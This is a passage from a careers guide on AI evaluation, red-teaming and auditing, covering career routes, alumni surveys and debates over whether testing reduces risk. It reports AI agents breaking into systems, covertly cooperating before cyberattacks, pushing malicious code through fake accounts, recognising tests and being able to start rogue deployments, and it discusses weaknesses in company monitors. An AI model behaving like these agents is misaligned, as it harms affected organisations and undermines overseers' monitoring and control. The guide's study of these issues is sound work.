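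His later jobs show how one role can restrict another. He runs ARC again, according to METR's *Paul Christiano* page, and has joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. He also still advises CAISI, but the foundation says he will recuse himself there from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. Anyone planning to combine government and industry work may want to ask which tasks they would have to give up.

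Some people enter evaluation from policy and related work. Jade Leung led OpenAI's governance team before becoming chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, and she also advises the British prime minister on AI. Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, became a senior adviser to the institute's American counterpart in 2024. According to METR's *Ajeya Cotra* page, Cotra moved from funding AI safety research at Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, to assessing risks at METR. She also has a degree in electrical engineering and computer science.

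### Security

Evaluators who attack agents already know how to find a weakness, reproduce it and report it, but many haven't run a corporate network or handled a live intrusion. Joey Melo, the contest winner now at CrowdStrike, didn't have this gap because he was already a penetration tester.

An evaluator can start gaining security experience at work, since test environments now need real containment. Useful projects include tracing every route by which an agent could reach the internet, or rehearsing with the security team how to respond if an agent escapes. Either would make a good write-up for a security employer, with the sensitive details removed. Adam Beaumont moved in the other direction, from chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, to interim director of the AI Security Institute.

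### Founding an evaluator or auditor

Founders need to know what a credible test looks like. They also have to raise money, hire people, negotiate access and decide which funders to turn down.

Beth Barnes did research at DeepMind and OpenAI, where she tested code models for misalignment before release, and then founded METR, according to METR's *Beth Barnes* page. NIST's biography credits Christiano with launching the same project. Both accounts can be right, because METR began inside ARC as ARC Evals. Barnes therefore didn't have to build a new organisation and a new kind of evaluation at the same time, and a founder today could also look for an existing organisation to start in.

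METR also hired for experience it lacked. An older version of METR's *Rajiv Dattani* page describes Dattani as a former McKinsey partner specialising in risk and regulation who became METR's chief operating officer and managed its relations with companies and funders.

An evaluation company can start small. Quentin Feuillade-Montixi, who had no academic background, took part in MATS, tested GPT-4 as a contractor for METR before its release, and then co-founded PRISM Eval, which built an automated red-teaming system. This account comes from his testimonial for MATS, which is a favourable source. For its autumn 2026 round, MATS added a track for founders with a stipend of $5,000 a month. Before leaving a job, someone who wants to start an audit business could try to get one paying customer to agree in writing to a scope, a price and the auditor's right to publish unwelcome results. If no customer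 will agree to publication, the business may have to rely on donations or sell something other than independent audits.

### Building capabilities

Moving from evaluation to reinforcement learning may require the least retraining. In reinforcement learning, developers use scores like an evaluator's as rewards and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. They can therefore use the same test environment to measure an ability or to train it.

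In *Announcing Mechanize, Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) say they will produce the "data and evals" needed to automate work completely. All three had worked at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that mainly researched and forecast AI progress, so they came from a neighbouring field rather than a safety-testing team. Fortune reports that Barnett had left Epoch by the time of the announcement, and that the head of the campaign group PauseAI US called Besiroglu a traitor.

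An evaluator seeking a production job may lack experience of training very large models and of changing code that hundreds of colleagues depend on. Contributing to a big open-source project, where maintainers reject changes that break something else, is good practice for working on shared code. Evaluators already on staff have an advantage, since companies often fill production jobs internally.

### What the alumni surveys can tell

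MATS has the best public data on what happens to people after a safety fellowship, though it covers alignment and safety research in general. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes and got 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of these respondents, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. MATS reports the combined figure of 78%, but an independent researcher can have a good grant or be looking for work. One respondent had been applying for safety jobs for years and found short-term grants too stressful.

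A 46% response rate means about 85 of roughly 157 alumni didn't reply. If none of them worked on alignment, the true share would be 36%, and if all of them did, it would be 90%. Neither extreme is likely, but someone who had left the field would have less reason to fill in the form, so the true share is probably below 78%.

The figure for capabilities work is even less certain. MATS reports 1.4%, which is one person. Two more answered too late to be counted, and including them would give three out of 74, or 4.1%. The "capabilities" label also evidently covers quite different jobs. According to a fuller copy of the MATS report, one of the three described working on Anthropic's pretraining team, one combined alignment with pretraining there, and one was helping start-ups that aim to improve AI safety.

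A second survey, in the third quarter of 2025, drew 123 replies, and a MATS working analysis used 106 of them. The analysis gives no response rate and includes a warning that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer. In its table, 83% to 100% of each cohort are at AI safety organisations, but in its text the range is 50% to 80% or more. The table also has at least half of every cohort at a leading AI company, so the categories must overlap or contain mistakes. Readers can't tell from these figures how many alumni went to each type of employer.

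In a 2026 recruiting notice, MATS says that 80% of its pre-2025 graduates work directly in AI safety or security and that 10% have co-founded active safety start-ups. The second figure leaves out start-ups that closed. Neither figure measures what happened to people who already had evaluation jobs.

### Why famous careers mislead

Epoch AI's *Announcing Epoch* names a founding team of seven. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, now runs Apollo Research, and another, Besiroglu, co-founded Mechanize. An evaluator starting today should expect much lower odds than two in seven of heading a well-known organisation. When Epoch started in 2022, someone competent could become one of the few experts on a subject within months. MATS alone has now trained more than 500 people, and many are competing for the same senior posts.

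Early entrants could also choose work that nobody had taken on yet. Barnes could help create the outside evaluation of advanced models because hardly anyone was doing it. METR now does that work, so a newcomer who copies her steps won't have the same opening.

People who left the field are much harder to find. An evaluator who returned to ordinary software, or gave up after a year of short contracts, is unlikely to have an official biography explaining why. Even the biographies of well-known people go out of date and leave out rejected applications and months without pay. Biographies are therefore good evidence that a career move is possible, but very poor evidence of how likely it is.

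### What a proper follow-up study would record

A useful study would start with everyone in an evaluation or red-teaming job on a fixed date, including contractors, and follow them for at least five years. Starting with today's senior evaluators would leave out everyone who had quit. Employers and platforms would have to help draw up the list, since public staff pages omit most contractors.

The researchers should record each person's previous field, contract, pay, main tasks and intended next step. Every year they should ask what the person does now, which jobs they applied for, which offers they turned down and why they left any job. Two people who don't know the employer could then classify each job as evaluation, alignment, policy, capabilities or something else, based on its tasks rather than its title, with written rules for mixed jobs.

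The researchers should look up people who stop replying and report their outcomes separately. They would also need a comparison group, such as applicants who narrowly missed getting an evaluation job, to estimate how much the job itself affected later careers.

A small study would give only rough estimates. If 20 of 200 evaluators moved into policy, the rate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 15%. Those 20 would be too few to compare engineers with red-teamers reliably.

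### From evaluation engineer to policy in two years

Suppose an engineer has run cyber evaluations at an American nonprofit for three years and wants to advise a congressional committee or federal agency. She chooses to work on what an outside audit of an AI company should contain, because officials have to settle that question and her experience helps answer it. She can do the first eight months of the plan in about five hours a week while keeping her job.

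| Months | What she produces | Signs that the plan is failing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | A two-page map of who decides what audits must contain | Nobody on the map needs a technical answer, or she finds the process too dull to follow |
| 4 to 8 | Two short memos and a formal comment on a draft rule or standard | Readers can't tell what she recommends, and nobody asks a further question |
| 9 to 15 | A placement of three to six months, and two pieces of work the host uses | Ten tailored applications produce no interview, or the host wants her only for demonstrations |
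| 16 to 24 | Applications for permanent policy jobs, backed by two policy referees | Employers interview her only for engineering jobs |

The map should show who drafts the text, who can block it, who controls the money and when the next decision is due. Her first version will probably be wrong, because an organisation chart doesn't show whose advice people trust, so she should ask at least three people who have worked in those offices to correct it. She should also check citizenship and clearance rules now, since they could rule out some federal jobs.

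Before she writes a memo or anything else for the public, she needs her employer's written permission and needs to know what is confidential. One memo could explain why an auditor who sees only a company's summary may miss a serious failure, and recommend access to a random sample of transcripts. She can test the memo by giving it to a friend outside technology for five minutes, then taking it back and asking what an official should do. If the friend talks about sampling error instead of transcript access, the memo needs rewriting.

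Employers told MATS that taking part in a real policy process is far more valuable than writing policy projects alone. MATS suggests placements in congressional offices, think tanks, government agencies and the Frontier Model Forum. Our engineer could ask for unpaid leave or a secondment, but she should first work out whether she can afford to live on a policy salary afterwards.

During a policy placement, an evaluator should work on something people disagree about. Suppose she wants companies to publish every audit transcript, but they refuse, and the final text gives only the regulator access. Policy staff may spend months getting a partial win like this. If she can see it only as a defeat, she probably wouldn't like the job.

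She should apply for jobs that involve drafting, negotiating or advising, and ask her host to describe what she changed. Doing one small evaluation every few months would keep her knowledge of models up to date, since that knowledge is her main advantage over candidates with more government experience.

A hiring freeze, an election or a vacant director's post can delay a good candidate for months, so until month 15 she should pay more attention to whether officials return with questions than to whether she gets job offers. If by then she has no placement and nobody has asked for her help twice, she should try for a different kind of job rather than repeat the same applications. She could use the memos and the map in a policy job at an evaluator, and try for government again once an official there knows her work.

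## Is this a high-impact career for someone worried about AI risk?

An evaluation reduces harm only if somebody acts on the result. Someone worried that AI could help terrorists build a weapon, or escape human control, should therefore consider what happens after the test as well as the test itself. Supporters point to flaws that companies fixed and projects they paused. Sceptics answer that many results lead to no changes, and that testing can make a reckless company look careful.

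### Four ways a test can reduce harm

A red-teamer can find a flaw that the company then fixes. This helps only if a real attacker could use the flaw, the report reaches someone able to fix it, and the fix stops more than the exact attack reported. All of this seems to have happened in July 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes how CAISI found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operated a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacked the agent could have taken control of the session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the holes within one business day.

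It is less clear whether other findings have reduced risk. METR's *Updates* list two three-week exercises, at Anthropic in March 2026 and OpenAI in October, in which testers found new weaknesses in the systems that monitor the companies' own agents. These discoveries reduce risk only once the companies have fixed the weaknesses.

An evaluation result can also trigger safeguards under a company's safety framework. For this to work, evaluators must elicit the dangerous capability, the score must cross a threshold the company set in advance, managers must respect that threshold, and the safeguard must be effective and cover all the traffic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a critic that the company has very strong biological safeguards because it saw concerning results in uplift trials (reprinted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026).

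The last link partly failed for almost a year. Anthropic released its first models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but the filters did not run on some traffic until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Better uplift trials would not have helped with that.

At OpenAI, a score changed a decision more directly. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company paused parts of the development of its Astra model after internal evaluations showed that the model had crossed a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

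Informing governments and the public is a slower route. Officials have to hear about a result while it is still current, understand it, and have the power and the will to act on it. METR's president told senators at a hearing on rogue AI agents that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed, according to *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026). Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) write in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that members of Congress had already demanded urgent action after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. More still has to happen before hearings and demands change a decision.

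OpenAI's public disclosure had a clearer effect on another company, leading Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR, staff found a fourth incident in a set that the scan had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Preparing for the review therefore helped uncover an incident before METR had analysed anything.

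The fourth route is better measurement. A new method helps if companies or regulators adopt it and it catches something the old one would have missed. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of sabotage. Its main objection was that the alignment tests could be less reliable if the model could tell it was being tested. Anthropic sent METR a revised version of the argument on 3 March. The review therefore changed Anthropic's written safety case, which is a smaller effect than changing how Anthropic used the model.

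METR has also changed what it measures. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that looked at the AI agents working inside each company over a month. In a June 2026 progress report, METR (2026) argued that repeating such company-wide assessments is much more promising for assessing misalignment than testing one model just before its release, because a company may use a model internally long before customers see it.

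The weakest link matters most, as some rough arithmetic with invented percentages shows. If each of the five links between a test and a working safeguard held 80% of the time, given that the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would hold about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If managers respected the line only 20% of the time, that figure would drop to about 8%. Making the test perfect would then raise it to only 10%, but getting managers to respect the line twice as often would raise it to 16%. Someone could use the same reasoning to decide between testing models and, say, drafting the rules that companies have to follow.

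### Whether a test can show that a model is safe

Apollo Research argued in *We Need a Science of Evals* (2024) that evaluations needed much more rigorous methods to have a real effect on decisions. Gabriel Mukobi was more pessimistic in *Reasons to Doubt the Impact of AI Risk Evaluations* (2024). He listed six ways evaluations might fail to improve understanding of AI risk, and four ways better understanding might still not reduce the risk. For example, the danger may come from how people use a system rather than from the system itself, or people may learn as much from ordinary experience as from the tests.

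Tools and elicitation have improved since then, but models have also become better at recognising tests. After the UK AISI incident in July 2026, newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in replays. Either better training or awareness of the test could explain the improvement, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which does.

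The best reply is that an evaluator may not need to know a model's motives if the model is too weak to do much harm. METR's pilot found that agents at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment" (running without the company's knowledge or control). But they were so bad at important parts of the process that they couldn't do meaningful damage, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). Only capability testing could have supplied this evidence of low risk, and the testing has to be repeated for every stronger model.

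Certifying that a model is too weak to be dangerous is becoming harder. In June 2026, METR tried to measure how long GPT-5.6 Sol could work on its own and could not get a usable estimate. An evaluator who joins now expecting to do this work may find that this part of the job disappears within a few years.

### Reassurance and neglect

Another worry is that companies will use tests mainly to reassure people. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues compared safety benchmarks with general ability across dozens of models. Many of the safety scores rose along with the models' general knowledge, reasoning and training compute. A company could therefore build a more capable model and present its higher safety score as progress on safety. The researchers recommend measuring qualities that don't simply improve with capability.

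Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the companies' safety practices, made a different criticism in June 2025. In AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, he wrote that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published test results that often looked alarming, then called the models safe without explaining why. He also thought the companies' tests brought out too little of what the models could do, and that the companies gave outsiders too little information to judge how much the tests had missed.

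Parts of that criticism are now out of date, at least for Anthropic. In the summer of 2025 it wrote a pilot report that argued its case explicitly, and METR reviewed it. METR (2025) says that it asked for more non-public evidence and that both the report and the review were revised several times. Anthropic's later reports also disclose facts that make the company look bad. The disclosures Mowshowitz lists in *Anthropic Risk Report* include an episode in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources and a production training run that trained directly on misaligned behaviour.

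Outside reviewers can also correct reassuring public statements. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it considered passing two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97, and pointed out that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Without METR, the public would have had only the more reassuring version.

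METR can still lend a company credibility without meaning to. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* in 2024 because people had begun to assume that METR oversaw the leading companies. She explained that METR had not claimed to audit anyone and had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. Readers often can't tell whether other evaluations were proper audits. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most published evaluation reports left out the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access.

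Managers can also continue as planned despite an accurate result. Mukobi's paper mentions that companies' commitments are hard to enforce, a problem that has become more serious since 2024. The safety advocate Nathan Calvin complains that the third version of Anthropic's safety framework dropped the company's promise to slow down or stop, even if other companies didn't, if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. That may well be sensible for a company facing competitors, but it makes an evaluator's result less likely to constrain the company.

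The events of summer 2026 show that companies sometimes act on bad news. OpenAI paused parts of Astra and said on 18 August that it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes the company made in the month after it disclosed its own incidents. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra notes that both companies reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety.

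Most of these changes, though, followed real break-ins rather than a worrying number in a system card. This fits Mukobi's doubt that evaluations add much to what people learn from ordinary experience. But the agents broke in during testing, and people learned what had happened because evaluators and investigators read the transcripts. Someone good at that kind of investigation may have more influence than someone who produces more test scores.

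### Tests as training material

A developer that can see a test can train on it, either deliberately or by collecting the answers from the internet. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that 64 of the tasks in HCAST, a collection METR built to test agents, have public solutions, or about 34% of the total. METR used 97 tasks in its benchmark, and it isn't clear how many of the 64 are among them. Scores could therefore be rising partly because models remember the answers.

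Keeping tasks private is the obvious remedy, but outsiders then have to trust the evaluator's description of them. The problem is subtler for tests of behaviour. Cotra writes that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has made a model better aligned or only better at alignment benchmarks.

Evaluation work may speed up the race to build more capable AI, which is a more serious problem for someone worried about AI risk than a spoiled benchmark. An evaluator who builds hundreds of realistic tasks may help developers train the ability the evaluator meant to warn about. Better elicitation can also improve products, and graphs of progress may attract investors.

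Paul Christiano gave the main reply in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He accepted that sharing such information might increase investment, but argued that the world would still face less risk if it understood what its models could do. His argument was easier to accept in 2023, when agents were weak. In November 2026 Anthropic had METR remove material from an assessment of how fast AI was accelerating the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic also has a commercial reason to keep such information from its competitors, so its explanation isn't proof that publication would have been harmful, but an auditor who wants everything published has to take that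 possibility seriously.

One evaluator probably has a small effect in most jobs, since developers spend far more on training tasks than evaluators do. The effect is likely to be largest for people who write long, realistic AI research tasks and give them to developers. They can reduce the danger by keeping the tasks private and asking for a written promise that nobody will train on them. Red-teamers who test for prompt injection have less to worry about, because a model that trains on their attacks should become harder to hijack.

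### Depending on the company

Outside evaluators need permission from the company they evaluate. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, isn't really independent and has no authority that Anthropic can't take back. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared centre where some of those employees also have desks. Gyges compares this with accountancy, where auditors who had lived with or dated the people they audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

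The comparison is fair for anyone who wants METR to act as a regulator. A company can end METR's access because it dislikes a report, which it couldn't do to a regulator. METR's defenders can answer that the alternative in 2026 is mostly no outside check, since CAISI has stopped publishing its results. They can also point to METR's critical review in May of Anthropic's February report, after which METR expected the company to revise the public version.

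Cotra would judge evaluators by their evidence. She wants outside investigators to publish enough for other scientists to reach their own conclusions, which would also expose an evaluator who was too friendly to AI companies. She thinks it is too early to verify companies' claims about losing control of AI, because the claims are too vague to prove or disprove, and that outsiders should spend more of their time producing new evidence. That job is closer to scientific research than to accountancy, and it would suit different applicants.

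Gyges complains that METR has too few people to check a large company. If that's true, it is a reason to join, because another good investigator should help a lot. Extra staff would have helped less in 2024, when access was the main obstacle. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic began giving six people at METR near-employee access in mid-October 2026 and has no veto over their risk analysis. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

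### METR's review of October 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this estimate on eight claims about the company's models as of 15 July. The first is that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. The third is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that runs through all of their behaviour. The sixth is that the company would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist.

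Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version.

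The review supports the sceptics' doubts about what tests can prove. After months of work by one of the best-funded safety teams in the world, the most convincing reason not to worry was that the models could not yet do enough damage. That reason would be weaker for a more capable model, even if its alignment were no worse. Readers who remember only that METR agreed with Anthropic will feel more reassured than the review justifies, which is what Barnes worried about in 2024.

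But the review would have poorly served a company that wanted only reassurance. Anthropic had the right to veto it or redact any part of it, but did neither. After hearing from the company, Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes to wording and method but did not change any conclusion. They also told the public that the hidden examples made the monitoring look worse, which readers could not have learned from the published report.

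The review is less impressive in its influence. It appeared more than three months after the date the risk report covered, too late to affect the decisions Anthropic had made by then. It could still affect how the company monitors its next models or writes its next report. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and describe their effort as relatively lightweight, so they could find faults in the argument more easily than in the systems.

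On 5 November, after seeing extensive non-public data, METR published a second review, covering the section of the same report on AI that automates research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that the risk was low, but finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could share the main conclusions of its accompanying assessment of research speed, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore had a better-informed verdict than in October, but were less able to check it.

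### Would another applicant do the job as well?

Suppose an evaluator would find ten serious flaws in a year and the next person on the employer's list would find nine. By taking the job, the evaluator increases the number of flaws found by only one. MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, turns away most of its applicants, so the next person on the list for a junior job is probably very good.

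That calculation assumes the employer would have found a replacement immediately. If the search had taken six months, the replacement would have found only four or five flaws in the first year, and the evaluator's contribution would rise to five or six. The calculation also ignores what the person who missed out does instead, which may be equally useful. 80,000 Hours, which had helped popularize the worry about replaceability, argued in 2015, for similar reasons, that people were giving it too much weight.

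How much impact someone has in this career depends on their seniority. Employers told MATS that people who can choose good questions and supervise others are rare. Such a person is hard to replace, and hiring them may also make it possible to hire two juniors. A beginner who would mainly run other people's tests is easier to replace, increasingly with an AI agent.

Mukobi warns that evaluation may also draw people and money away from other safety work. A strong researcher might contribute more by finding out how to train a model that doesn't deceive people than by measuring how often current models do.

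### Three jobs compared

The arguments apply with different force to someone who attacks safeguards, someone who measures dangerous abilities, and someone who checks a company from outside.

| | Safeguard red-teamer | Capability evaluator | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | Often quick, if engineers can fix the flaw | Large when a score can stop or change a project, otherwise slight | Can correct public claims and prompt a company to look harder, but can't order anything |
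| Replaceability | High for common jailbreaks, low for new attacks on agents or monitoring | High for running existing tests, low for designing new ones | Low, because few people have both the technical skill and the company's trust |
| Possible harm | A leaked attack, or a safer-looking product that speeds up the release of a dangerous model | Tasks that become training material, or an agent that escapes during a test | False reassurance, or a leak of several companies' secrets |

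Safeguard red-teaming has the easiest results to count, and fixing a vulnerability helps whatever the company's motives. But these fixes do little to stop a model that pursues its own aims, so the job suits people who worry mainly about misuse or about criminals hijacking agents. Red-teamers who attack a company's internal monitoring are an exception, since that monitoring is supposed to catch a misbehaving model.

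Capability evaluators can have the largest effect through a single result, as the pause at OpenAI shows, but they can also have the least to show for a year's work if no model crosses a threshold. Their work also carries physical-world risks. Several times in 2026, agents reached real systems after evaluators had deliberately removed the agents' safeguards.

An outside auditor deals with more than one company and can tell the public what insiders can't, but that position also makes the auditor a target. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for using public models and used it to spend a large amount of credits. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody got sensitive information, but considered both incidents near-misses. If an auditor with poor security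 lost one company's secrets, the harm could outweigh the good of reviewing another company's report.

### When each side is right

The case for joining is strongest when the candidate can name a decision that the team's next result could change and who would change it. At a company, that might be a manager who has delayed a launch before. At METR or an institute, it might be a regulator who has asked for the answer, or a company that has already rewritten a report after criticism. The case is also stronger if the team is short of the candidate's particular skills, and if the candidate would be willing to publish or resign if the employer tried to bury a result.

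Sceptics are right about jobs where the results would go into a system card for a release the company has already approved. They are also right about jobs that mostly involve building training-grade tasks for AI developers, if the candidate's main fear is that AI is advancing too fast. Someone with an unusual talent for alignment research, or a real chance of writing the rules that make test results binding, should probably do that instead.

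The answer also depends on how soon someone expects models that could cause a catastrophe. If they are some years away, there is time to improve the tests and for governments to give them legal force, and an evaluator who starts now could be senior by the time those models arrive. If they are only a year or two away, a beginner's training may take up most of the remaining time, while an experienced security engineer or investigator could be useful within weeks. Someone who thinks no company can build such models safely, however well it tests them, has little reason to help a company pass its own tests, but may still want to work for an outside auditor that publishes its findings.
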